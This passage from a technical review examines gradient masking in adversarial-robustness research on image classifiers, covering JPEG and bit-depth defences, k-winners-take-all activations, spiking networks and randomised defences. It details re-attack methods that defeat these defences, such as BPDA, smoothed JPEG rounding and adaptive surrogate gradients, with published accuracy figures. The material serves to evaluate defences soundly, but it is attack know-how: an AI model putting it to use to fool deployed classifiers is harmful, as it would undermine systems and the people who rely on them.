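The study also found masking in networks trained on one-step attacks, a cause that Tramèr and colleagues had already identified. More surprisingly, it found masking in a network trained normally except for a limit on the size of each weight update. This network's accuracy was 11.5% under PGD, 41.0% under SPSA and 0% under AutoAttack.

### Low-precision networks and test code

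Engineers often quantise networks to run them on cheap hardware, storing their numbers in a coarse format such as 8-bit integers. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that heavily quantised networks can look robust because the rounding removes the gradient. It adds that attackers can easily get around this, for example with transfer attacks from a full-precision copy, whose gradients still point in roughly the right direction.

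Quantisation need not make a network look falsely robust if the attack allows for the rounding. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested networks that read electrical brain signals to guess which of four movements a person is imagining. It simulated 8-bit rounding in a way that lets gradients through, much as BPDA does. PGD reduced the full-precision network's accuracy from 57.39% to 22.83%, and an 8-bit version's from 57.42% to 22.57%. Adversarial examples made on the full-precision network reduced the 8-bit version's accuracy to 22.78%, so the direct attack was slightly stronger than the transfer attack, as expected when gradients are useful to the attacker. On a real low-power device, which ran most but not all of the computation in 8 bits, about 98% of this network's predictions under attack matched the simulation.

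These results cover two small designs and only gradient-based attacks. They suggest that 8-bit rounding barely moved the decision boundary, but they don't show how well an attack would work if it differentiated the rounding naively.

Low precision in the attack's own calculations can mask gradients even when the model is unchanged. Yu and colleagues put the largest relative rounding error at $2^{-10}$ for 16-bit numbers, compared with $2^{-23}$ for 32-bit ones. The usual 16-bit format also has a smaller range, so the wrong class's probability rounds to zero once the correct logit leads by about 17. Even the ballot mark that kept its gradient would have lost it in this format, because its lead was 36.6.

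Processing pictures in batches can also weaken an attack. Redgrave and Crum (2023) attacked four ordinary ImageNet networks in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*. Standard software averages the loss over a batch, which divides each picture's gradient by the batch size. On InceptionV3, one of the four networks, the success rate of PGD in $\ell_2$ fell from 94.54% with one picture at a time to 85.47% with batches of 128. Summing the losses instead of averaging them removed the effect without extra computation.

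Dividing a gradient by 128 doesn't change its direction, so the harm probably comes from gradients that were already close to the smallest nonzero value the number format can store, or from code that adds a small constant before dividing by the gradient's length. Redgrave and Crum attribute the harm to vanishing gradients, and their attacks were weaker in 16-bit arithmetic, which is consistent with that explanation.

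### Why honest researchers miss it

When the gradient is zero, an attack returns the original picture without an error, and the network labels it correctly, so it counts as robust. Training also looks normal, because the loss gradient normally vanishes on examples the network has learned well. The only visible sign may be a higher robustness score, which is what the researchers hoped to see. Nayebi and Ganguli also had a plausible theory that predicted the improvement.

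Feature Scatter passes both of the checks that work for the earlier examples. Its gradients are not zero, so it passes a count of the pictures that the attack left unchanged, which would have exposed the masking in the saturated networks. PGD with no limit on the change reduces its accuracy to 0%, so it also passes the unlimited-budget check that exposed the masking in the ballot classifiers.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* compares this kind of learned masking to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure was meant to capture. It proposes tests that need little computation. One compares the directions of the changes made by FGSM and PGD, with a score of 1 meaning that the directions are the same. A network trained with PGD scored 0.72, Feature Scatter 0.48, Adversarial Interpolation 0.45 and the network with limited updates 0.12.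 But an ordinary undefended network, which PGD broke completely, scored 0.06, so a low score is suspicious only when the network also appears robust.

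## Re-attacks on non-differentiable input transformations

Some defences add a rounding step in front of a network, such as bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression or one of several special encodings. Their proposers had reason to expect protection because adversarial changes are small and rounding discards small differences. But rounding also destroys the gradient, so a failed gradient attack doesn't show whether rounding removed the adversarial changes or the attacker couldn't find the right ones.

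### Why compression seemed promising

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) examined JPEG compression as a possible defense against adversarial images in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) then proposed compressing every image before classifying it. JPEG discards detail that people barely notice, so it might also remove adversarial changes, which are similarly hard to see.

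In early experiments, JPEG compression sharply reduced the success of DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. This happened even at quality 100, which hardly compresses an image. DeepFool's examples are only just across the boundary, so almost any disturbance will push them back. The result shows that these examples were fragile, and an attacker who knows about the compression can aim for examples that survive it.

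Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five transformations on ImageNet, including JPEG compression at quality 75 and reducing each colour to 3 bits. They treated the missing gradient as an advantage, writing that the ideal transformation would be "complex, non-differentiable, and potentially stochastic". They also listed differentiability as a drawback of adversarial training, because it leaves the trained network open to gradient attacks. This reasoning confuses how easily an attacker can find adversarial examples with whether they exist.

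The attackers in these experiments never knew which transformation the defender used. Even so, Guo and colleagues found JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction weak when the attacker had the network that the defender had trained on transformed pictures. They considered two randomised methods more promising. One rebuilds the picture from a random subset of its pixels, and the other rebuilds it from patches of other pictures.

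### Where JPEG stops the gradient

JPEG first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and averages the colour channels over two-by-two squares of pixels. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values. A discrete cosine transform rewrites each block as 64 coefficients, which give the strength of 64 wave patterns from flat to very fine. All of these steps are linear, so gradients can be computed through them.

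The next step divides each coefficient $F$ by an entry $Q$ from a fixed table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. To decode the picture, the program multiplies by $Q$ again and reverses the earlier steps. The coefficient therefore becomes

$$\hat F = Q \cdot \mathrm{round}(F/Q).$$

As in the staircase classifier, the rounding makes the gradient of the whole chain zero. Fardin, Alam and colleagues (*MetaCloak-JPEG*, 2026) measured this on face photographs that they wanted to protect from deepfake software. Through standard JPEG, the gradient was exactly zero at every pixel. When they gave rounding a derivative of 1, the gradient was nonzero at every pixel. They used only four pictures, but the zero gradient also follows from the formula.

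JPEG removes some changes because its quantization table has larger entries for finer patterns. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4 on the 0–255 scale and uses all of that on one pattern in the brightness channel. Raising every pixel in a block by 4 raises the flat pattern's coefficient by 32. At quality 50, the table entry for that pattern is 16, so the rounded value moves by two steps and the change survives. For the finest pattern, the same limit lets the attacker move the coefficient by at most 26, and the table entry is 99, so a coefficient that started near zero rounds back to zero. At quality 75, the entry is only about 50, so the change would just survive.

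An attacker therefore needs to know which patterns get through. Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, supplied this information in 2017 by replacing $\mathrm{round}(u)$ with

$$\mathrm{round}(u) + (u-\mathrm{round}(u))^3.$$

This approximation never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125, and its slope is $3(u-\mathrm{round}(u))^2$. A coefficient of 5 has a slope of 0.29 when divided by a table entry of 16, but only 0.008 when divided by 99. The attack therefore concentrates on patterns near a rounding threshold and mostly leaves alone those that JPEG will erase. The simplest form of BPDA, which treats JPEG as if it returned its input unchanged, doesn't make this distinction.

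### JPEG with and without a usable gradient

Shin and Song attacked a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives its accuracy with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 3/255. All three attacks took ten steps, and every test used real JPEG compression.

| Source of the gradient | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
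| Network alone | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| Network behind smoothed JPEG, quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| Three quality levels and no JPEG, combined | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

At quality 50, the smoothed gradient reduced accuracy from 30.4% to 0.6%, about as low as the undefended network's. The third row also shows that at quality 25 the same examples worked no better than examples made without any knowledge of JPEG. Keeping the quality level secret would therefore give a defender some protection against this attack, but much less against one that combines several levels.

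*Keep It Real* repeated the comparison with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using all 50,000 validation images except where marked in the table. Accuracy without an attack was 70.30%.

| Attack on the network behind JPEG | Steps | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker ignores JPEG | 10 | 65.68% | 60.76% | 49.48% |
| BPDA, JPEG treated as returning its input | 10 | 18.70% | 10.01% | 6.58% |
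| Smoothed JPEG | 10 | 8.72% | 5.19% | 2.86% |
| BPDA with a network trained to imitate JPEG, on a smaller sample | 100 | 5.19% | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| Smoothed JPEG, on 5,000 pictures | 400 | 0.26% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The attacker with smoothed JPEG both knows about the defence and has a useful gradient, so the drop from 65.68% to 8.72% can't all be attributed to masking. The first attacker doesn't know about JPEG and so wastes effort on changes that JPEG removes. The second row helps separate the two advantages. That attacker runs JPEG and sees its output but learns nothing from its derivative, and this alone accounts for 47 of the 57 points. Isolating the effect of masking would require a comparison with an attacker who knows about JPEG but uses its true derivative. That attacker would get a gradient of zero and leave accuracy near 70%.

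The second row also matters for *Feature Distillation* (2018), which redesigned JPEG to protect neural networks. It describes BPDA as a state-of-the-art attack, but the formula it gives is for the simple version, which takes the classifier's gradient at the compressed picture. A good score against that version is weak evidence of robustness, because against ordinary JPEG it left the classifier with more than twice the accuracy that the smoothed gradient did with the same number of steps.

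The lower rows also show that a re-attack can overestimate robustness. JPEG is deterministic, so 65.68% was too high as an estimate of worst-case robustness. The 400-step attack showed that the ten-step result of 8.72% was too high as well. Someone who stopped at ten steps could have reported that JPEG gives a small but real benefit. A successful re-attack proves that the old number was wrong, but its own result is only a new upper limit on robustness. Here that limit is so close to zero that the remaining uncertainty hardly matters.

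### Compressing fifty times

An experiment on repeated compression isolates masking better. Earlier work had claimed that compressing and decompressing an image many times makes the defence stronger. *Keep It Real* tested a defence with 50 passes of JPEG, using PGD with a budget of 8/255. When the attack computed its gradient through all 50 passes, accuracy fell only from 69.92% to 67.92%. When it used the gradient of a single pass against the same defence, accuracy fell to 7.10%. A defence with only one pass had 5.50% accuracy under attack, so the other 49 passes added less than two percentage points.

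Only the gradient calculation changed, while the defence, the budget and the attacker's knowledge stayed the same. A further check used a classifier with no compression, which an ordinary gradient attack would break easily. PGD with a gradient computed through 25 passes of smoothed JPEG reduced its accuracy only from 80.64% to 78.94%. That gradient was therefore close to useless even where adversarial examples were certainly plentiful. This is probably because one pass leaves most coefficients close to whole multiples of their table entries, where the slope of the smoothed JPEG is nearly zero, so each further pass removes more of the gradient.

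### Fewer colours and thermometer codes

Bit-depth reduction applies the staircase from the one-input classifier to every colour value. With 3 bits there are eight levels, each covering 32 of the 256 possible values. If the values in a photograph are spread evenly, an attacker with a budget of 8 can push about 44% of them into a neighbouring level. Rounding then changes each of those values by about 36 in total, more than four times the budget, and erases any change to the other 56%.

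A defender could use fewer levels, with fewer edges between them, but the picture then loses detail that the classifier needs. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) analyses this trade-off by grouping all pictures that round to the same result. It concludes that such defences are unlikely to work on CIFAR-10 with an ordinarily trained network, and that few kinds of preprocessing can make such a network robust without a significant loss of accuracy.

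Athalye and colleagues got past bit-depth reduction and JPEG with the simplest form of BPDA. For the two randomised methods of Guo and colleagues, they also averaged over the random choices. The strongest of the five transformations had kept over 60% accuracy when the change's $\ell_2$ norm was 1% of the image's, but its accuracy fell to 0% under the new attack.

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like the mercury in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman et al. (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, combined it with adversarial training and reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16%. However, adversarial examples transferred from a different network reduced accuracy to 67% in their tests, and a transfer attack that beats a white-box one is a warning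 sign of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA with a smooth ramp in place of each jump and cut accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding in the same comparison. They think that training against a weak attack had left the network unprepared for a stronger one. Without adversarial training, the encoding had kept accuracy at 50% under the original attack, but their attack reduced it to 0%.

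### The case for realistic reconstructions

*Keep It Real* also argues that some compressors do make a classifier harder to fool, for reasons other than masking. These are learned compressors, which use neural networks to encode and decode pictures. Some are trained mainly to keep each pixel close to the original. Others are also trained to produce natural-looking pictures, a property the paper calls realism, so they replace discarded detail with plausible inventions, such as the texture of leaves on a tree. The paper proposes that realistic output stays close to the kind of picture the classifier learned from, and that the invented detail covers up adversarial changes.

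Two of the compressors, CRDR and MRIC, have a setting that controls realism, so the comparison can vary realism while keeping the network fixed. The table shows how a ResNet-50 performs under the strongest attack tried on each, with a budget of 4/255. The last column is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without an attack.

| Compressor | Realism | No attack | Under attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
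| CRDR | Low | 46.02% | 16.30% | 35% |
| CRDR | High | 61.72% | 34.50% | 56% |
| MRIC | Low | 52.80% | 26.68% | 51% |
| MRIC | High | 63.06% | 39.00% | 62% |

Part of the benefit comes from the classifier making fewer mistakes on realistic images even without an attack. But the share of its unattacked accuracy that it keeps under attack also rises, by a lot for CRDR and by less for MRIC.

Several checks support the claim that masking doesn't explain the difference. Hyperprior, the learned compressor whose gradient worked no better than random noise, is an example of masking in these tests. It kept 78.84% under an attack with its own gradient, 48.76% when the attacker ignored the compressor and 0.98% when the attacker used a trained imitation of it. For high-realism CRDR, by contrast, the compressor's own gradient gave the strongest of these three attacks, leaving 35.88%, compared with 47.62%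 for the imitation and 59.80% when the attacker ignored the compressor.

At 16/255 this order seems to reverse, since the imitation attack left 7.98% accuracy and the attack using CRDR's own gradient left 13.93%. *Keep It Real* takes this as a sign of more masking at large budgets, but the imitation attack ran for 100 steps and the other for only ten. In a separate run on 5,000 images, 100 steps with CRDR's own gradient left 2.54%. The gradient is therefore probably better than the paper's comparison suggests, which supports the paper's case.

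The researchers also measured how rough the loss was around attacked pictures. Its standard deviation was 0.334 with low realism and 0.316 with high realism, so realism didn't make the loss rougher. Both values are about six times the 0.054 measured for the classifier alone. The similar values in the two settings are good evidence that masking doesn't explain the gap between them, but they don't show how much masking the settings share.

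*Keep It Real* also argues that high-realism CRDR's accuracy at small budgets is more likely to be genuine because it loses nearly all its accuracy at large budgets. This argument is weaker, because Feature Scatter's accuracy also fell to zero when PGD could change the input without limit, even though masking hid much of its weakness at the normal budget.

Most of the attacks on learned compressors took ten steps, which was too few. On the 5,000 images, with a budget of 4/255, the accuracy of high-realism CRDR fell from 36.10% at ten steps to 23.30% at 50, 20.84% at 100 and 19.22% at 400. The accuracy of the low-realism version fell from 16.24% at ten steps to 7.68% at 400. The gap between them therefore shrank from 20 points to less than 12, though the ratio of their accuracies rose from 2.2 to 2.5. At 400 steps and a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 6.46% for the high-realism version and 1.52%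 for the low-realism version.

Some masking also remains. Using gradients from a less realistic setting made attacks on high-realism CRDR slightly stronger, lowering accuracy at 8/255 from 23.92% to 21.18%. When the defence applied CRDR several times, the best attack computed its gradient through fewer passes than the defence used, as with JPEG. All the attacks were versions of PGD, so there is no gradient-free result for comparison. The study also left out compressors based on diffusion models, which produce the most realistic pictures, because attacking them at scale would have required too much computation.

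So realism probably does make these attacks harder, and the 19.22% is an upper limit on the accuracy of high-realism CRDR at 4/255. Adversarial training gives far higher accuracy. Eleven leading ImageNet models from RobustBench kept between 58% and 71% accuracy under PGD at the same budget, and putting CRDR in front of them lowered every figure by 3.9 to 6.0 points. *Keep It Real* suggests that this may happen because compression discards features that robust models rely on, or because the models have adapted so closely to clean images and PGD's changes that any other alteration lowers their accuracy.

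## Re-attacks on networks with discontinuous activations

BPDA is easy to apply to an input transformation such as JPEG compression because the output closely resembles the input. It is harder to apply when the discontinuity is inside the network, in the activation function that each layer applies to its outputs. k-winners-take-all networks use discontinuous activations to defeat gradient attacks, while spiking networks use them because all-or-nothing signals save energy.

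### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, asked whether they could make a network's adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated". They replaced the usual ReLUs with the k-winners-take-all activation, or k-WTA, which keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

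Suppose a layer's outputs before the activation are 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50, and $k=2$. The next layer receives 3.00, 2.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the third output to 2.02, the next layer receives 3.00, 0, 2.02 and 0. Two of its inputs have jumped by about 2, although no output changed by more than 0.02. A ReLU doesn't cause these jumps because it switches on and off where its output is zero. A k-WTA unit switches at the level of the $k$-th largest output, which is higher when $k$ is smaller, so keeping fewer winners makes the jumps larger. Each jump can also change the winners in later layers.

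Between jumps the network is linear and its gradient is correct, but only within a tiny region. Xiao and colleagues proved that as a layer with random weights gets wider, a smaller change is enough to almost certainly alter the set of winners. The theorem does not cover whether the predicted class changes too. They argued that training still works because one update to the weights changes the winners for only a few training examples, so the total loss hardly jumps. They expected BPDA to fail because they knew of no smooth approximation to k-WTA, and because the errors of any approximation would build up from layer to layer.

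They also pointed out that transfer attacks did worse than white-box attacks, so a common warning sign of masking was absent. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues replied in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that transfer attacks are often weak because separately trained networks can differ a lot internally. They estimated that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also describes the original transfer test as weak and not adaptive.

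Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, compared with 20 to 40 in the original tests. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the loss near a picture, it stayed almost flat, jumped, and stayed flat again within a change of 0.1% to the input. They therefore averaged over a much wider area, using 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the picture at each of 100 steps. The noise had a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the perturbation budget.

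The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of about 8/255. The k-WTA networks keep 10% of each layer's outputs.

| Training | Activation | No attack | Strongest original attack | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0% | Not tested |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | Not tested |
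| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

It isn't entirely clear what the attack averaged. The paper proposes estimating the slope from finite differences, but its printed formula averages the network's gradients at the perturbed pictures. The two methods differ for a discontinuous function such as the staircase, because the jumps change the scores but not the gradients. Averaging gradients could still work on k-WTA, where the flat-looking pieces have small slopes. The ambiguity doesn't affect the final accuracies, which come from the defended network itself.

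The new attack also used about two million evaluations per picture, far more computation than the original attacks used, and no comparison gave plain PGD the same amount. The erratic loss is good evidence of masking, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from better directions and how much from more searching.

Adversarial training normally gives a ReLU network substantial robustness, but it gave the k-WTA network almost none, probably because the attack used in training was too weak, as with thermometer encoding. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the jumps in k-WTA may also create new adversarial examples where a smoother network would classify correctly.

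### The spike and its surrogate

Neurons in a spiking network communicate through pulses over several time steps. Each one has a membrane potential $u$, which rises or falls with the weighted spikes it receives and usually leaks away over time. When the potential reaches a threshold $V$, the neuron fires and resets. Its output is

$$s = H(u - V), \qquad H(z) = \begin{cases} 1 & z \ge 0,\\ 0 & z < 0.\end{cases}$$

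As with the staircase, the derivative is zero except at the jump, so the exact gradient is useless for both training and attacks. The usual solution is to keep real spikes in the forward pass but replace the derivative in the backward pass with a surrogate gradient, a bump centred on the threshold. BPDA applies the same idea to attacks.

In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025) explain that a surrogate with a narrow bump makes most gradients vanish, while one with a wide bump poorly reflects how the loss changes. They add that engineers choose the training surrogate for adjusting the weights, so it may work poorly for attacking the input. The finished network doesn't need a surrogate to run, so an attacker can pick a different one.

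Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, trained most of their networks with a triangular surrogate, $2\max(0, 1-|x|)$, where $x$ is the potential minus the threshold. A neuron whose potential is more than 1 from its threshold passes back no gradient. An attacker who reuses this surrogate therefore loses much of the gradient, but not all of it, as the success rates below show.

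### Measuring how far a surrogate vanishes

Wang and colleagues scale each surrogate $g$ so that the area under it is 1, and define its degree of vanishing at $x$ as

$$G(x) = \int_{-|x|}^{|x|} g(t)\,dt.$$

$G$ is the share of the bump's area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does. It is 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 far out in the tail, where little gradient remains. For the true derivative of a spike, $G$ is 1 everywhere except at the threshold.

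Their main surrogate has the form

$$g(x) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left(1+(\pi\alpha x/2)^2\right)}, \qquad G(x) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\pi\alpha |x|}{2}\right),$$

where a larger $\alpha$ makes the bump narrower. With $\alpha=2$, a neuron 0.1 from its threshold has a $G$ of 0.19, and one at a distance of 1 has a $G$ of 0.80. No single width suits both.

The attack therefore gives every neuron its own width at every time step, and updates it for each picture as the attack proceeds. $G$ is concave in the distance from the threshold, so its average can't exceed its value at the average distance. Setting $\alpha$ to a constant divided by the neuron's average distance therefore keeps average vanishing at or below a chosen level $A$. With $A=0.87$ the constant is about 3.07, so a neuron that averages 0.1 from its threshold gets $\alpha\approx31$, and one that averages 1 gets $\alpha\approx3.1$.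 In practice, the attack tracks a moving average of the distance and widens the bump a little more when the distance varies a lot. It searches for the $A$ that works best on each network.

The tests covered CIFAR-10, the similar 100-class CIFAR-100, and CIFAR10-DVS, a set of recordings from a camera that registers changes in brightness. All the networks had some form of adversarial training. The main ones were a 19-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a nine-layer network for CIFAR10-DVS. The table shows attack success rates with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps of a PGD variant that adapts its step for each pixel. HART is an earlier attack that combines firing rates with spike timing.

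| Data and network | Training surrogate | HART | Adaptive surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 75.11% | 79.49% | 88.44% |
| CIFAR-10, with a penalty that makes gradients sparse | 60.37% | 67.71% | 77.00% |
| CIFAR-10, parallel spiking neurons | 78.62% | 43.43% | 98.56% |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial training | 88.26% | 90.80% | 93.19% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, standard adversarial training | 35.40% | 34.80% | 49.10% |

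In the first row, the share of attacks that failed fell from 24.9% to 11.6%, so more than half of the apparent resistance disappeared. For the parallel spiking neurons, which have no reset and learn their own thresholds, the share fell from 21.4% to 1.4%. Under HART, 56.6% of attacks failed on the parallel neurons and 20.5% on the standard ones, so the weaker network looked much stronger than the other. HART's derivation assumes a particular kind of neuron, which probably explains why it failed here.

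Only the surrogate differed between the columns, so these gaps are good evidence of masking. Tuning the width of a fixed triangular surrogate raised attack success on the first network from 75.11% to 81.07%, and letting the width adapt raised it to 89.53%. The gains weren't always large, and on networks that turn each picture into random spikes, HART did slightly better than the adaptive surrogate.

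### Networks trained with random feedback

Backpropagation sends the error back through each layer using that layer's own weights. Brains have no known way to do this, so some researchers use local learning rules that avoid it. One such rule, feedback alignment, replaces the weights in the backward pass with fixed random matrices. The network still learns, but the signal that reaches the input is no longer the gradient.

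Akrout (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*, attacked non-spiking digit classifiers with this random signal. Accuracy stayed near 97% for every budget up to 1, and he took this as real robustness. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 allows any change to the image, as it did for the ballot classifiers. Adversarial examples from a network trained by backpropagation also fooled the digit classifiers.

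Lin and Sengupta (2025) found the same effect in spiking networks in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*. FGSM became weaker as they used random matrices in more layers of the backward pass. They then copied the trained weights into an otherwise identical network that used ordinary backpropagation with a surrogate gradient, and attacked that network. This was the strongest of the attacks they compared on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and gesture recordings.

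They argue that random feedback is a source of obfuscation outside the three usual types. Its cause is different, since it involves no non-differentiable operation, test-time randomness or long chain of computation, but its effect is an incorrect gradient, as with shattered gradients. The error is in the attack rather than the model, because a network's gradient depends on its weights and structure, not on how it learned them, and the non-spiking versions have usable gradients. The copied network computes the same function as the original, so attacking it amounts to calculating the original's gradient correctly. Calling random feedback a new type of masking therefore seems too strong, although the warning is useful to anyone who reuses training code for an attack.

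Their figures for the remaining robustness are also uncertain, because PGD took only three steps and its step size of 0.07 was larger than any of the CIFAR-10 budgets.

### Robustness under stronger attacks

Some spiking networks remain more robust than others under better attacks. In tests by Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, 23.0% of attacks failed against networks trained with a penalty for dense gradients, about twice the share for standard adversarial training.

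In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) took an adversarially trained non-spiking network, removed 90% of its weights, converted it to a spiking network and trained it further. They attacked it using 19 surrogates, which are different approximations of the gradient, and counted an image as broken if any of them worked. One-step attacks with a budget of 8/255 left 54.8% accuracy with the surrogate used in training, 50.4% with the best single surrogate and 41.1% with all of them together, so different surrogates broke different images. The straight-through estimator, the simplest form of BPDA, treats each spike as if it returned its input. It had been enough to defeat bit-depth reduction, but here it left 88.8% accuracy, compared with 89.5% without an attack.

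The next table compares this network with a spiking network trained from scratch and with the ordinary network, all with 90% of their weights removed. The budget is again 8/255.

| Attack | Spiking, from scratch | Spiking, converted | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 89.5% | 92.3% |
| Self-tuning PGD | 8.8% | 21.1% | 19.3% |
| Square Attack, 500 queries | 47.9% | 52.3% | 61.1% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 32.2% | 36.3% | 32.7% |

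The converted network was more robust than the one trained from scratch under both gradient and gradient-free attacks, so masking is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The evidence that spikes themselves add robustness is weaker. The ordinary network did better at 500 queries, and with a budget of 2/255 it kept 79.5% accuracy under self-tuning PGD, compared with 62.6% for the converted one. The Square Attack also uses the network's output scores, which change in jumps in a spiking network. This could slow the search without removing any adversarial examples.

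### No exact gradient to compare with

An evaluator can check an ordinary network's computed gradient against small measured changes in the loss. For a spiking network, those changes are zero almost everywhere, so the only practical test of a surrogate gradient is how many adversarial examples it finds. The ranking of surrogates can depend on how many steps the attack runs. Lun and colleagues reported that their surrogate, which adapts to the spread of potentials, outperformed earlier attacks. Wang and colleagues found it weaker than the surrogate used in training, and suggest that earlier comparisons, which used ten steps, had favored attacks that merely started faster. Wang and colleagues' own attack was still finding a few more adversarial examples after 1,000 steps.

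This makes new defences hard to judge. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports 40% fewer neurons near their thresholds and sparser gradients. A small change can then flip fewer neurons, which is real protection, but fewer neurons also pass a useful gradient to the attacker. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) uses stable gradient norms to rule out masking, but a norm does not measure direction. *MPD-SGR* (2025) argues that its robustness is genuine partly because black-box attacks did worse than white-box ones, although the same was true of k-WTA before its accuracy fell to zero.

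Exact verification would avoid the problem on small networks, because a mixed-integer program can represent a spike as a binary variable. But each neuron needs one such variable for every time step, so a network that runs for eight steps could need eight times as many as an ordinary network of the same size.

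## Re-attacks on randomised defences

Random choices at test time can make the gradient too noisy to follow, or make a single test of an adversarial example unreliable. An attacker can overcome both by taking more samples, so randomness can give lasting robustness only if it changes the classifier itself in a way that leaves fewer adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their re-attacks that randomness rarely helps a defence unless it has a principled role in the design.

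### Plain PGD with more steps

PGD can average out noise over many small steps, even without EOT, as the sampling-noise calculation showed. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* tested whether this is enough in practice by repeating five published attacks with one gradient per step. The table shows four of them, with the total number of gradients each attack computed per picture.

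| Defence | Gradients with averaging | Success | Gradients without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random removal of activations | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-WTA | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |

Plain PGD did almost as well in these four cases, with less computation. k-WTA isn't random, but Tramèr and colleagues had attacked it by averaging over noise they added themselves. This result shows that a long enough search breaks it without averaging. Against the fifth defence, plain PGD succeeded 96.1% of the time and PGD with averaging succeeded 100% of the time, with each attack computing 4,000 gradients.

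Averaging gradients helped against stronger randomness. With heavy Gaussian noise (a standard deviation of 0.5) on ImageNet pictures, 1,000 steps using one gradient each produced the attacker's chosen label 34.8% of the time. Taking 100 steps that each averaged ten gradients raised this to 40.3% with the same total number of gradients.

### Why the protection fades with training

Randomly transforming a network's input causes it to make more mistakes, so developers usually fine-tune it on transformed images. The same paper argues that fine-tuning restores accuracy by teaching the network to ignore the randomness, and that this also removes the protection.

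It proves this for a simple problem with one input and two classes. The inputs in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The undefended classifier puts its boundary at 0. The defence adds random noise with an average of 1, which pushes inputs to the right, and fine-tuning moves the boundary to 1 to compensate. The defence then takes a majority vote over many runs. The table shows the results for a budget of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

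| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, no fine-tuning | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise and fine-tuning | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, fine-tuning and a vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The paper measures robustness as the share of correct answers that survive the attack, shown in the last column. By that measure, the noise helps at first, and the benefit fades as accuracy recovers. But accuracy under attack is never higher than without the defence. The noise causes mistakes on inputs near the decision boundary, where an attacker could have changed the model's answer anyway.

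Experiments with real networks showed a similar pattern. With up to six random transformations in front of a network for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, fine-tuning raised accuracy above 90% and attack success to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise, fine-tuning made attacks much more successful, though the noise kept more of its defensive effect than the random transformations did.

In the one-input problem, the vote returns exactly the original boundary, so it can't add robustness. A neural network's boundary is much more irregular, and averaging over noise can move it away from an input, so the proof doesn't rule out every use of noise.

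### A barrage of random transformations

In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies many transformations, such as cropping, blurring and JPEG compression, in random order. They reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training on ImageNet.

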